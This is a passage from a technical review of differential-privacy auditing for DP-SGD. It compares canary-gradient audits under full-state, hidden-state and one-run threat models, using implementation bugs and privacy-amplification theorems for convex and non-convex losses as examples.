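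Only the dataset attack came close to the ceiling. Its crafter labels random inputs with the untrained model's predictions, so that they should produce no gradient. DP-SGD's noise would soon change the model so that its predictions no longer matched those labels, so the auditor also sets the learning rate to zero. This is legitimate because the guarantee holds for every choice of settings, though nobody would train a model that way. That leaves only a canary and Gaussian noise, as in the idealised derivation above. With an ordinary dataset, the other gradients also move the watermarked parameters, which makes the canary harder to detect.

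Nasr and colleagues concluded that the accounting was tight and that better proofs would no longer provide "free privacy" unless they adopted new assumptions. That conclusion has held up. The same paper's claim that the hostile dataset is only marginally more effective than a real one such as CIFAR-10 looks weaker in hindsight. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues wrote that the earlier audit with chosen gradients on CIFAR-10 had measured an ε below 1 when the theoretical ε was 8, a gap they called noticeable.

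The 2021 paper also found that seeing every model was barely better than seeing only the last one. But the auditor there used the intermediate models only to compute the canary's average or maximum loss over training. The loss is an indirect measure of what went into an update, while the projection test uses the update itself. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the loss as a score than about the value of seeing every step.

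### Ordinary data and two runs

*Tight Auditing* did without the hostile dataset. Nasr and colleagues used a Dirac canary, a gradient with C in one coordinate and zero everywhere else, and scored each step by the dot product of the noisy sum with the canary. They also tried spreading the canary evenly over all coordinates and drawing it at random. The Dirac canary did slightly better, and changing its nonzero coordinate at each step instead of keeping it fixed made little difference.

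The auditor needs fewer training runs because each step counts as a separate trial. Nasr and colleagues trained one model without the canary and one with it in every batch. A run of 2,500 steps then gives 2,500 scores on each side, whereas earlier audits got one score from each trained model. The auditor applies a threshold to the scores to get error rates, which give a lower bound on the leakage of a single step. The auditor then finds the noise level that would explain that bound and calculates the ε of a full run at that noise level.

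The results for a Wide ResNet (a common type of image network) on CIFAR-10 are averages over ten repetitions of the audit. The first two result columns use the error curve of DP-SGD's own noise, and the last uses the direct formula.

| Theoretical ε | Noise curve, Clopper-Pearson | Noise curve, Bayesian | Direct formula, Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 3.40 | 3.73 | 1.37 |
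| 8 | 5.80 | 7.09 | 3.63 |
| 16 | 11.14 | 13.95 | 5.25 |

At a theoretical ε of 8, even the direct formula gives 3.63, far more than the value below 1 from 2021. The improvement therefore seems to come from better ways of both collecting scores and converting them, although Nasr and colleagues credit mainly the conversion. The figures in the Bayesian column best support the word "tight", but they come from credible intervals, which express what an auditor should believe given a prior distribution over the error rates and are not confidence bounds. Nasr and colleagues say it is unclear how the approximations behind this method translate into a statistically sound lower bound. An auditor who wants a conventional 95% guarantee can establish a lower bound of 5.80, compared with the theoretical 8.

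The dataset made little difference. At a theoretical ε of 8, the Clopper-Pearson figures were 6.12 for a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, 6.40 for Purchase and 7.14 for images made of random pixels with random labels. Lu and colleagues suggested in 2022 that leakage depends on the dataset, but Nasr and colleagues attribute that impression to weak attacks. The dataset matters little because, when the projection test uses a Dirac canary, the rest of the data affects the result only through one coordinate out of many.

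Two runs are too few for some configurations. In the example with σ = 10 and T = 100, they would provide 100 scores on each side, and the two groups' centres would differ by 0.1 standard deviations. The sampling error of that difference is about 0.14 standard deviations, so the audit would probably find nothing. The CIFAR-10 runs were easier to audit, partly because they had 25 times as many steps. They also needed much less noise for the same ε, because each batch held about 4,096 of the 50,000 images and the privacy accounting factors in that an ordinary image enters only about 8% of batches. A canary that enters every batch is therefore easier to detect at each step than in the example.

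Relying on single steps also limits what the result proves, because the audit measures the noise in a typical step and takes the effects of composition and random batches from theory. Cebere and colleagues contrast this with auditing a complete training run. Steinke and colleagues offer some independent support for the theory of composition. In their full-state audits, one step and 1,000 steps gave about the same empirical ε when they adjusted the noise to keep the theoretical ε constant. The dataset attack of 2021 also supports it, since the auditor combined the evidence from whole runs and still got 3.6 out of 4.

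### Finding bugs

Measuring single steps is useful for debugging. Nasr and colleagues deliberately introduced three faults into DP-SGD code with a claimed ε of 1.27, and compared their method with earlier ways of converting an attack's errors into a bound on ε.

The first fault was clipping the batch's average gradient instead of each example's gradient, which lets a single example change the sum by far more than the noise can hide. Every method found a violation. The new method gave a bound above 35, while the earlier ones gave bounds below 10, which could suggest that the code still offered some protection.

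The second fault limited the random number generator to 100 seeds, so only 100 noise vectors were possible. The official DP-SGD example for JAX, Google's numerical computing library, had contained a related error, in which it reused a random key for different groups of parameters. The new method and that of Lu and colleagues detected the seed fault. The direct formula missed it with both Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals.

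The third fault was too little noise. Programmers can easily cause this when training runs on several machines and each one adds noise to its own average before the results are combined. The new method detected the problem when the true ε was 1.57, while the others still missed it at 2.17. This is probably the most useful of the three results, because code that adds slightly too little noise gives no other sign that anything is wrong.

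Each of these tests examined one step at a time, and Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that such an audit would probably miss a bug in how the code draws its batches. The faults an audit can detect also depend on where the canary enters the computation. In the paper's prose, the canary joins the other gradients before clipping, but in its pseudocode the canary is added after clipping and noise. An auditor who followed the pseudocode exactly could not use the canary to find a fault in the clipping code, because the canary would never pass through it.

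Annamalai and colleagues object more broadly that this kind of audit, though efficient and tight, requires aggressive changes to the implementation and may therefore fail to detect a large class of bugs. A developer can reasonably use it as a unit test for clipping and noise, but not as a replacement for testing the whole training pipeline.

### One run with thousands of canaries

Training twice doubles the computation, which is still a lot for a large model. Steinke and colleagues used a single run. They flipped a separate coin to decide whether to include each of 5,000 gradient canaries, and assigned each canary its own coordinate. They scored each canary by summing its projections over all the steps, as in the test above. On CIFAR-10, the audited values of ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 8. At a theoretical ε of 8, the audited model reached 76% accuracy,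 compared with 78% without the canaries.

More canaries gave tighter bounds, though with diminishing returns. Adding up to 10,000 ordinary training examples made no difference, presumably because they hardly affected the canaries' coordinates.

The scores carry about as much information as scores can, so most of the gap must come from how the auditor converts them into ε. Steinke and colleagues show this with an idealised example without any training. They give 100,000 canaries Gaussian scores with a separation of μ = 1, as in the example with 100 steps, so the correct ε is again 4.38. Guessing on all the canaries would give a low success rate, while guessing on very few would leave a large sampling error. The best compromise is 1,510 guesses, of which 1,439 are right. That yields ε ≥ 2.675, about 60% of the true value. The same method is nearly tight for randomised response, which reports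 each coin flip truthfully with a fixed probability. With 10,000 guesses, it yields ε ≥ 3.87 when the true value is 4.

Steinke and colleagues trace the difference to δ. The definition of DP allows an algorithm to reveal an unusual amount about many canaries at once in one run out of 20. An auditor who wants 95% confidence has to allow for having observed that run, which in effect multiplies δ by hundreds or thousands. Nobody expects DP-SGD to behave like this, but a method designed for any DP algorithm cannot rule it out.

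Later work has mostly tried to rule it out by assuming more about the mechanism. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, keep the independent coin flips but test the run against the full curve of error rates that the mechanism is supposed to satisfy. A single pair of ε and δ describes only part of that curve. The same idea made the two-run audit tight, and it has the same drawback here, since the auditor must assume the right curve. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) treats each coin flip as a bit sent to the auditor through a noisy channel, and uses this to work out when a single run can be enough. Its one-run audits of DP-SGD give better lower bounds than the earlier approach and catch a bug in a faulty implementation.

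It is less clear whether a one-run audit can ever be fully tight for DP-SGD. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) distinguishes validity from asymptotic tightness. An audit is valid if its lower bound rarely exceeds the true ε, and asymptotically tight if, for some pair of datasets, the bound approaches the true ε as evidence accumulates. Auditing with many runs has both properties. One-run auditing is valid, but experiments by Steinke and colleagues suggest that it is not asymptotically tight for some algorithms. If so, adding canaries would not close the gap between the bound and the true ε for those algorithms.

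For auditors who can read the noisy gradients, the pessimism of Annamalai and colleagues (2025) now looks somewhat dated. They judged that audits both efficient and tight were still far out of reach for mechanisms as complex as DP-SGD, even under strong threat models. Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) have since reported tight results in *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* for several kinds of DP algorithm, including (ε, δ)-DP algorithms for which they say all previous one-run methods failed. For DP-SGD, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) reached 6.7 out of 8, above the 5.80 that Nasr and colleagues got from two runs with Clopper-Pearson intervals, though the experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly.

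All the audits above require the auditor to decide at random what goes into training, but many people who want to audit a model can't control its training data. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) removes the need for this random choice.

### Real examples in place of chosen gradients

An auditor who sees every step but may plant only real inputs can use the same projection test. The training code computes the canary's gradient, and the auditor uses the current model to compute it too, then projects the noisy sum onto it. The test can be weaker if the gradient is shorter than C or points in a direction that the other examples' gradients share.

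If the canary's clipped gradient has length rₜC at step t, the total becomes μ = √(Σ rₜ²)/σ. In the example with 100 steps, a gradient at half the permitted length throughout gives μ = 0.5, and ε falls from about 4.4 to about 2.0. A gradient at full length for the first 25 steps and zero afterwards gives the same result.

In *Tight Auditing*, Nasr and colleagues compare four ways to make such a canary. The simplest is to give a test image a random wrong label. The second is to use a blank image, with every pixel set to zero. The third is to alter a random test image with projected gradient descent, a standard way to make small changes that cause a classifier to get an image wrong.

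The fourth canary, their own design, is an image crafted so that its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the dataset's average gradient, which addresses the problem of direction. An adversary under DP is not allowed to see the batch's gradients without noise, so the auditor estimates the average from other images of the same kind as the training data. This canary gave significantly tighter bounds than the other three.

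The tightness lost by using crafted canaries instead of chosen gradients depended mainly on the network. For the Wide ResNet, the bounds stayed almost tight up to a theoretical ε of about 10, whatever the dataset. For the smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10, there was a large gap, even though chosen gradients had worked slightly better on that network than on the Wide ResNet when measured with Clopper-Pearson intervals. So an auditor who sees every step does not always need to invent a gradient, but it is hard to tell in advance when a real example will be enough.

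Nasr and colleagues obtained these figures from scores collected in only the first 250 of the 2,500 steps, because those steps gave a larger bound than the whole run. Their conversion to a total ε starts from the leakage of a typical step, so if early steps leak more than later ones, the figures overstate what the canary revealed over the whole run. In the extreme case where the canary had no effect after step 250, the calculation would overstate μ by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, leaving aside the random choice of batches. The Wide ResNet result is good evidence that a real input can produce a nearly worst-case gradient early in training, but weaker evidence that one can do so throughout.

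Nasr and colleagues do not explain the decline over training. One possible cause is that the gradient gets shorter. Their crafting procedure controls only the gradient's direction, and it starts from an ordinary image with its correct label. As the model learns to classify such images, the loss falls and the gradient tends to shrink, possibly to well below C. This would fit their observation that the decline did not appear on the dataset of random pixels and labels, where there is no pattern to learn. A shrinking gradient would not explain why the convolutional network did so much worse from the start.

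## Is the audit still tight when only the final model is visible?

The audit is still tight if the canary's gradient has the full length C, always points in the same direction and enters every batch. Cebere and colleagues showed this for image networks with an auditor who compares only the first and last values of a single parameter.

Most earlier hidden-state audits planted a mislabelled example and found an ε well below the theoretical value. The gap could mean either that hiding the intermediate models protected the example or that the attacks were weak. Theory did not settle which, because the proofs that hiding helps mostly cover convex problems, and neural network training is not convex.

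If a hidden-state audit reaches the theoretical ε, hiding the other models has gained nothing in the worst case.

### A sequence of gradients chosen in advance

The auditor must write down the canary's gradient for every step before training starts. The auditor knows the initial parameters θ₀ and the contents of every batch, but never sees the noise or any model between the first and the last. Cebere and colleagues reveal the batches to measure only the effect of hiding the intermediate models.

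They also keep the learning rate, clipping norm and noise level the same at every step. Otherwise an auditor could set the learning rate to zero whenever the canary was absent, as in the dataset attack of 2021. The model would not change in those steps, so hiding them would make no difference.

This audit takes one score from each complete model, unlike the single-step audit in *Tight Auditing*. It therefore needs thousands of models, but it tests the whole training run directly.

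Cebere and colleagues built two versions of the attack. In the simpler one, the auditor picks a parameter at random and uses the same Dirac canary at every step, with all of C in that parameter's coordinate.

In the other version, the auditor first simulates training and picks the parameter that moves least. The simulation can include DP-SGD's noise or leave out both noise and clipping. The auditor can rank parameters by their total movement over all the steps or by the distance between their first and last values. Simulating without noise or clipping and ranking by total movement worked best. A plausible reason is that a parameter can move far from its first value and return, which comparing only the first and last values would miss.

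Both versions use the same score, the change in the chosen parameter from θ₀ to the final model θ_T.

### Why one parameter is enough

Write d for the chosen coordinate, B for the batch size and Gₜ for the sum of the genuine clipped gradients in that coordinate at step t. Adding up the DP-SGD updates and rearranging gives

−(B/η) · (θ_T − θ₀)[d] = Σ Gₜ + b·TC + Σ Zₜ[d],

where b is 1 if the canary took part and 0 if it did not. The minus sign is there because training moves parameters against the gradient.

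Suppose the genuine gradients add almost nothing in this coordinate. What remains is the total that a full-state auditor gets by adding up the projections, a shift of TC in noise of standard deviation √T·σC, so again

μ = TC / (√T · σC) = √T/σ.

Hiding the intermediate models does not weaken the audit here. Every step has the same shift and the same amount of noise, so the total across steps contains all the useful information, and gradient descent computes that total as it runs.

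The main experiments on CIFAR-10 used σ = 4, 250 steps, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128. With C = 1, the canary moves its parameter by about 0.02 over the whole run, and the noise in that parameter has a standard deviation of about 0.005. That gives μ = 3.95, or an ε of about 24 at δ = 10⁻⁵. This is a very weak privacy guarantee, but it is suitable for testing whether the two bounds meet.

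In the hidden state, the canary has to keep pushing the same parameter. In the full state, Nasr and colleagues could move it to a new parameter at each step with little effect on the result. If an auditor did that in the hidden state, each of the T parameters would get a single push of C but collect noise from all T steps, and even combining them perfectly would give only μ = 1/σ. With σ = 4, ε would drop from about 24 to about 0.9.

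### When genuine gradients get in the way

A full-state auditor who knows the data and the batches can compute the genuine gradients at each model and subtract them, but a hidden-state auditor cannot because it never sees the models those gradients depend on.

A constant contribution from the genuine gradients would not weaken the audit, because it would shift the scores with and without the canary by the same amount. The contribution is a problem if it varies from run to run, which adds noise to the scores, or if it depends on the canary. The second problem arises when the canary pushes a parameter that matters to the model's predictions away from a good value. This raises the loss, and the genuine gradients push the parameter back.

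Cebere and colleagues argue that this interference is negligible in large networks. They estimate that a batch contributes around C·B/p to each coordinate on average, where p is the number of parameters. This looks too low, because clipping limits a gradient's Euclidean length, and a gradient of length C spread evenly over p coordinates has C/√p in each. The table applies both calculations to the three networks in the experiments, with two assumptions about the signs of the spread-out gradients.

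| Network | Parameters | Batch size | Estimate C·B/p | Even spread, random signs | Even spread, equal signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 11,173,962 | 128 | 0.00001 C | 0.003 C | 0.04 C |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 62,006 | 128 | 0.002 C | 0.05 C | 0.5 C |
| Fully connected network, Housing | 68 | 400 | 5.9 C | 2.4 C | 49 C |

The canary contributes C at each step, so it dominates its coordinate in the ResNet under any of these assumptions. In the ConvNet it does so as long as the genuine gradients do not all have the same sign in that coordinate. In the 68-parameter network the genuine gradients can easily outweigh it, so the canary may not dominate a coordinate chosen at random.

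### The experiments

For each experiment, Cebere and colleagues trained 5,000 models and flipped a coin for each one to decide whether to insert the canary. They converted the error rates into ε with the Gaussian formula at 95% confidence. The CIFAR-10 experiments took about 3,500 GPU hours, including longer runs with less frequent canaries.

On CIFAR-10, the random coordinate was enough for a tight audit of both the ConvNet and the ResNet at clipping norms of 1, 2 and 4. Choosing the coordinate by simulation made no difference. The audit was also tight for an AlexNet pretrained on public images when only its last layer was trained on CIFAR-10.

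The results for the Housing network were consistent with the table. The bound was clearly below the theoretical ε when the coordinate was random, but it was nearly tight and varied little over five runs when the coordinate was chosen by simulation. Even a network with 68 parameters therefore had at least one that the genuine gradients changed very little.

Cebere and colleagues also tried a canary that points in a random direction across all the parameters, an idea from *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning* (2023). They scored it by the cosine of the angle between the canary and the model's total change. On the Housing data, this did worse than the one-coordinate attacks. A random direction includes a little of every parameter, so the auditor can't avoid the ones that training changes most.

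Pradhan and colleagues later reused the least-moved coordinate to test the case where one record replaces another. The two records have gradients of C and −C in that coordinate, so the centres lie 2TC apart and μ doubles if the record enters every batch. They audited the last layer of an image model fine-tuned on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, a text classifier, and a small network trained from scratch on shopping records. In all three, the empirical ε was close to the theoretical value for replacement.

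That is useful support, because they drew their batches at random and trained the shopping network with a private version of Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's updates. The attack remained strong even though the simple sum in the derivation no longer holds exactly in that setting. It weakened as the canary entered fewer batches.

### Comparison with a loss-based attack

As a baseline, Cebere and colleagues used the standard hidden-state attack, which checks the final model's loss on a mislabelled training example. In their tests at k = 1, its bound was never tight and in some settings was very loose. On the Housing data, it also performed worse than every gradient canary, including the random direction.

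Part of the trouble is that DP-SGD scales its noise to the clipping norm C even when the canary's gradient is shorter than C. At the start of training, a mislabelled image produced a much shorter gradient in the small ConvNet than in the ResNet. If an image's gradient has length 1, raising C from 1 to 4 leaves the gradient unchanged but makes the noise four times as large, so μ for that step falls from 1/σ to 1/(4σ). A crafted gradient grows with C, so its μ stays at 1/σ.

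The other weakness is using the loss as the score, because the loss depends on every parameter and on how well the model has learned everything else. An auditor who crafts gradients, by contrast, knows exactly which parameter the canary should have moved.

The comparison changes the canary and the score together, so it does not show how much each contributes to the gap. It does show that a loose loss-based audit is poor evidence that hiding the intermediate models protects privacy. In these experiments, an auditor with a better canary and a better score could reach the theoretical ε using only the final model.

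### The threshold and the starting weights

Cebere and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on the same 5,000 scores they used to count errors, which saved them from training more models. They argue that this is harmless because DP limits every possible classifier. But DP limits a classifier's true error rates, and the auditor has only estimates of them, so the stated 95% confidence is too high.

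*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) makes this objection to two audits that use only the final model, apparently including this one. In its re-analysis, valid methods lower the bound by 74% in a case where the theoretical ε is 1 and by 12% where it is 10.

For the large networks at k = 1, the auditor can avoid this problem by calculating both centres, 0 and TC, before training and setting the threshold halfway between them. With μ = 3.95 and 2,500 models on each side, a flawless attack would make about 60 errors of each kind. The confidence limits would give μ ≥ 3.74 and an ε of at least 22, compared with the theoretical 24. The original choice of threshold therefore probably did not create the tight result at this noise level, but the same shortcut could distort the result badly at a much smaller ε, where the two groups of scores overlap heavily.

 

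The starting weights matter too, because the score subtracts θ₀, which most outsiders do not know. Cebere and colleagues report that hiding a random initialisation made no visible difference for a network on CIFAR-10, because it adds only a little variance. This is hard to reconcile with the settings they list. They tested Xavier initialisation, which gives the weights of a layer with 400 inputs and 120 outputs a standard deviation of about 0.06, while at C = 1 the canary moves its parameter by only 0.02. An auditor who had to guess the starting value of such a weight would see μ fall from 3.95 to about 0.3. A larger C would help, and so would a parameter that always starts at zero, as biases often do. Until someone explains the discrepancy, it is safer to assume that the audit is tight only for an auditor who knows θ₀.

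### A record in every batch

Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the intermediate models does not amplify a data point's privacy if DP-SGD uses that point at every step. A developer who trains on the full dataset at each step therefore can't claim a smaller ε just for withholding the checkpoints. The conclusion concerns the worst gradients that clipping allows, and the audit does not show whether any real example would produce them.

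The result also concerns plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate. If the learning rate changes, some steps affect the final model more than others, and the attack yields μ = Σηₜ / (σ·√Σηₜ²). For a rate that falls linearly to zero, this is about 13% below √T/σ. A full-state auditor could rescale each update and still reach √T/σ.

Strong weight decay, which shrinks every parameter a little at each step, would weaken the attack further because the early pushes would fade. If each step shrank the parameters by 1%, μ would stay below about 14/σ however long training lasted. Cebere and colleagues consider it unrealistic for large networks to use decay strong enough to guarantee such a limit.

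The most important assumption in practice is that the canary is inserted at every step. With random batches of 128 from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, an ordinary image enters about one batch in 390, so it would probably not appear in 250 steps. Steps without the canary between its appearances add noise to its parameter but no signal, and the same attack falls short of the theoretical ε.

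## Does hiding the intermediate models protect a record that is used only occasionally?

Hiding the intermediate models protects such a record if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Neural networks have non-convex losses, and for them the protection is much weaker in the worst case, because the gradients of other records can carry this record's influence through to the final model.

### The gain if gradients simply add up

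The one-parameter attack of Cebere and colleagues gives a first estimate of the possible gain. Suppose the canary enters every k-th step, or T/k steps in all, and the genuine gradients add nothing to its coordinate. A full-state auditor can ignore the steps without the canary, which gives μ = √(T/k)/σ. A hidden-state auditor gets a total shift of (T/k)·C in noise from all T steps, so

μ = (T/k)·C / (√T·σC) = √T/(kσ),

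which is the full-state value divided by √k.

Cebere and colleagues audited k = 5 and k = 25 on CIFAR-10, lengthening training so that the canary was always used in 250 steps. The theoretical ε stays at about 24 because only the steps that use the canary count toward it. The table shows the additive model's predictions for σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Insertion period k | Training steps | Full-state μ | Full-state ε | Predicted hidden-state μ | Predicted hidden-state ε |
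|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 3.95 | 24 | 3.95 | 24 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 3.95 | 24 | 1.77 | 8.6 |
| 25 | 6,250 | 3.95 | 24 | 0.79 | 3.3 |

In the audits, the lower bound fell short of the theoretical ε at k = 5 and fell further at k = 25. Choosing the coordinate by simulation did not help at k = 5. The attack still beat the loss-based attack by a large margin. Cebere and colleagues present these results as graphs, so they can be compared with the predictions only qualitatively.

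Only a proof could show that every attack gets weaker in this way.

### Amplification by iteration

Feldman, Mironov and colleagues (2018), in *Privacy Amplification by Iteration*, gave the first such proof. It requires every update to be contractive, which means that applying the same update to two different models never moves them farther apart. A gradient step has this property if the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is not too high. (Smooth means that the gradient changes at a limited rate. If that rate is at most M, the learning rate must be at most 2/M.)

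Suppose two training runs differ in one record, and the step that uses it leaves the two models a distance s apart. From then on both runs use the same data, and each step adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every parameter. Feldman and colleagues measure leakage by Rényi divergence, a family of distances between probability distributions, indexed by an order r. Two Gaussians with standard deviation ν whose centres are a distance a apart have a divergence of ra²/(2ν²).

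The proof spreads the distance s over the noise of many steps. Each step's noise hides a part of it, and contraction guarantees that the remainder doesn't grow in the meantime. If T steps each hide s/T, the total divergence is at most

T · r(s/T)²/(2ν²) = rs²/(2Tν²).

The divergence grows with the square of the distance the noise must hide, so hiding that distance in many small parts gives a smaller total than hiding it all at once. The result is the divergence between two Gaussians with μ = s/(ν√T), so the gain is again a factor of √T, where T is the number of steps. The additive model is the worst case for this theorem, because Feldman and colleagues show that every contractive update hides the difference at least as well as the identity map, under which each step only adds noise.

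For a single pass over n records, one record per step, the theorem gives the record at step t a divergence bound proportional to 1/(n + 1 − t). The first record's bound is therefore 1/n of the last one's. With 10,000 records, μ, which scales with the square root of the divergence, falls a hundredfold for the first record and not at all for the last. The order can be public, whereas the composition of random batches must stay secret. A developer with some public data could train on the private records first and finish on the public ones, so that every private record benefits from later noise.

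The additive model gives the last record more protection, because noise from earlier steps also masks its coordinate. A theorem that holds for all convex losses cannot include this extra protection, because if the loss is sharply curved, one step can move every model to nearly the same point. That erases the earlier noise just before the last record's gradient is added.

### Many passes over the data

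Feldman and colleagues' single-pass result does not cover training that returns to the same record in every epoch. Composition over the epochs gives a Rényi divergence that grows in proportion to their number. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (Ye and Shokri, 2022) proves that the divergence levels off instead if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curving upwards at least as steeply as some fixed parabola).

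In their analysis, each step that uses the record adds a fixed amount to the divergence, and each step that doesn't use it shrinks the divergence by a factor. The two effects eventually balance. One of their examples has 50 records in batches of two, a fixed order of batches and a learning rate of 0.02. If a single use with no later noise gives a divergence of 1, their formula gives a limit of about 0.19 for a record in the first batch of each epoch and about 1.16 for one in the last, however long training continues. Composition gives 100 after 100 epochs. Random batches can lower the bound further.

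Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, dropped strong convexity. Their loss is convex and smooth, and its gradients have length at most L. After each step, the algorithm projects the model back onto a convex set of diameter D, which means that it replaces any model outside the set with the nearest point inside. They show that the bound stops growing after roughly

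T̄ = nD/(Lη)

steps, where n is the number of records. The proof starts from the fact that, T̄ steps before the end, the two models can be at most D apart, whatever happened earlier. It counts the leakage of the last T̄ steps as if they were visible and uses the noise in those same steps to hide the distance D. Altschuler and Talwar also give a matching lower bound, so for a wide range of settings the result is correct up to a constant factor.

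The burn-in period T̄ can be very long, although it is described as small. With n = 50,000 records, D = 10, L = 1 and η = 0.1, it is five million steps, ignoring constants, or 50,000 epochs with batches of 500. For strongly convex losses, T̄ grows only logarithmically with n, so the result is more useful for problems such as regularised logistic regression.

These theorems may not cover DP-SGD even when the loss is convex. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, repeat Altschuler and Talwar's warning that clipped gradients need not be the gradients of any convex loss. This problem does not arise if no gradient is long enough to need clipping.

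### Bounds without convexity

On a non-convex error surface, a gradient step can move two nearby models further apart, as when they are on opposite sides of a ridge and each descends its own side. Altschuler and Talwar regarded this as a basic obstacle to their method and doubted whether a convergent bound could hold without convexity.

Asoodeh and Diaz found one by relying on the noise alone. They consider DP-SGD with clipping and projection onto a bounded set. However far apart two models are within the set, the noise from the next step makes their distributions overlap to some extent, so every step erases some of the past. If p is the probability that a batch contains the record, their bound for a fixed ε is

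δ ≤ pθ · (1 − [(1 − p)θ]ᵀ) / (1 − (1 − p)θ).

Here θ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the difference between two models can remain after one step. It is roughly the δ that the Gaussian DP formula gives when μ equals the diameter of the set divided by the noise added to each parameter.

The bound is useful only when the ratio of the set's diameter to the noise's standard deviation is small, which is a serious limitation. Asoodeh and Diaz illustrate the bound with a set of diameter 3 and noise of standard deviation 1 at every step. For ε = 3 and p = 0.001, θ is a little under 0.6 and δ levels off at about 0.001. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Cebere and colleagues, each step added noise of only about 0.0003 to a parameter. With the same diameter, the ratio would be nearly 10,000, θ would be indistinguishable from 1, and δ would level off at 1, which gives no privacy guarantee.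 Cebere and colleagues also consider projection onto a small set unrealistic for large networks.

*Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (Chien and Li, 2024) instead extends the argument of Feldman and colleagues. If the loss is smooth but not convex, each update can multiply the distance between two models by at most c = 1 + ηM. The proof still spreads the distance over later steps, but the distance may now grow at each step, so noise added j steps later counts for only c⁻²ʲ as much.

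These weights have a finite sum, 1/(c² − 1). When ηM = 0.01, an unlimited number of later steps hides a difference only about as well as 50 steps would in the convex case, reducing μ by a factor of about seven. When ηM = 1, the sum is equivalent to only a third of a step, so the gain disappears. On a non-convex surface, therefore, this method can't show that a record's influence eventually vanishes, even if training never uses the record again.

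Chien and Li can also replace smoothness with a weaker limit on how abruptly the gradient changes, but without strong convexity they still need the model's parameters to stay within a bounded set. They estimated the relevant constants for a two-layer network but did not claim that neural networks satisfy the condition in general.

### Why the accounting cannot claim the √k gain

The additive model assumes that the genuine gradients do not depend on the canary. In a neural network, each gradient depends on the current model, which the canary has changed. A small push at step 1 could move the model over a ridge in the loss surface, after which every genuine gradient would move it farther down the other side. The push could then be easier to detect in the final model than the additive model predicts, even though training used the canary only once.

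A privacy analysis that assumes nothing about the loss surface can rely only on the post-processing rule. Under this rule, further computation on a private output cannot increase the leakage unless it uses the record again. The rule doesn't imply that the leakage falls, so training steps that don't use the record leave the theoretical ε unchanged.

Cebere and colleagues tested how much such steering could preserve by letting the auditor design the error surface as well as the canary's gradient. Their model has a single parameter, and the canary enters only the first step. In units of the summed gradient, the first step gives

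θ₁ = Z₁ without the canary, or θ₁ = C + Z₁ with it,

where Z₁ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC. If all later gradients were constant, the noise would keep accumulating and μ would fall to 1/(σ√T). For σ = 1 and 25 steps, ε would drop from about 4.4 to 0.7.

Instead, the auditor puts a ridge at C/2, halfway between the two centres. If the parameter is above C/2, all B genuine gradients in the batch push it up by the maximum that clipping allows, a total of BC. If it is below, they push it down by the same amount. (The printed equations have the push in the opposite direction and divide only the later steps by B. The version here follows the behaviour that Cebere and colleagues describe.)

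At σ = 1, the first step puts the parameter on the side of the ridge that matches the canary's presence or absence 69% of the time. Each later step pushes it farther in the same direction, so an auditor who sees only the final value can tell which side it was on after the first step and guess from that whether the canary was present.

This works if the push is strong compared with the noise. The push has size BC and the noise σC, so their ratio is B/σ. Cebere and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 16 and values of σ from 1 to 8, for up to 25 steps. With batches of 16, the audit matched the theoretical ε at every noise level, so hiding the later models gave no extra protection. With small batches and a lot of noise, the noise could move the parameter back across the ridge before the pushes had moved it far enough away. The empirical ε then fell for a while and levelled off below the theoretical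 value but above zero.

Cebere and colleagues confirmed numerically that C/2 is the best threshold, but only for two steps, so a better surface might recover more of the signal in small batches. The tight result also depends on the Gaussian conversion, which can overestimate ε here. If the final model reveals only which side of the ridge θ₁ is on, the error rates at σ = 1 support an ε of about 0.8, compared with 4.4 for someone who sees θ₁ itself.

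### A loss function that records the whole run

Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, avoids the second problem with a loss function that stores much more than one bit. The construction also covers random batches, where the canary enters each step with probability q. With C = 1, the best test for an auditor who sees every step computes a score for each noisy value v,

L(v) = log( q · p(v | 1)/p(v | 0) + 1 − q ),

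where p(v | 1) and p(v | 0) are the densities of v with and without the canary in the batch. The auditor adds up the scores and compares the total with a threshold. By a classic result in statistics, no other test has a lower false negative rate at the same false positive rate.

Annamalai's loss function makes training itself calculate this total. The model is a single number whose higher digits hold the running total, while its lower digits hold the latest noisy value. At each step the gradient function does three things:

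1. It rounds the parameter to the nearest 10 to read off the running total, and takes the remainder as v.
2. It computes L(v) to two decimal places.
3. It produces gradients that remove v from the lower digits and add its score to the higher ones.

The correction would be far too large for one clipped gradient, so the gradient of each record in the batch carries an equal part of it. Annamalai used a dataset of ten billion zeros, with a single 1 as the canary. The auditor applies the gradient function once more to the final model to get the total for the whole run.

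Annamalai ran this 5,000 times with the canary and 5,000 times without. One configuration had 1,024 steps and a sampling rate of 0.01, so the canary entered only about ten batches. The empirical ε matched the theoretical values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, and the error rates followed the full-state curve closely. Annamalai reported no confidence intervals, and some estimates were slightly above the theoretical value. Neither matters much, because the construction explains why the final model contains the full-state test result.

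Annamalai concludes that no amplification result can hold for all non-convex losses. Cebere and colleagues agree about large batches but object that Annamalai implicitly assumes them in the construction and so overlooks the possible gain in small ones. The two positions are compatible because a single counterexample rules out a theorem for every loss and every batch size, but not a theorem restricted to small batches, or to smooth losses on a bounded set, as in Chien and Li's work.

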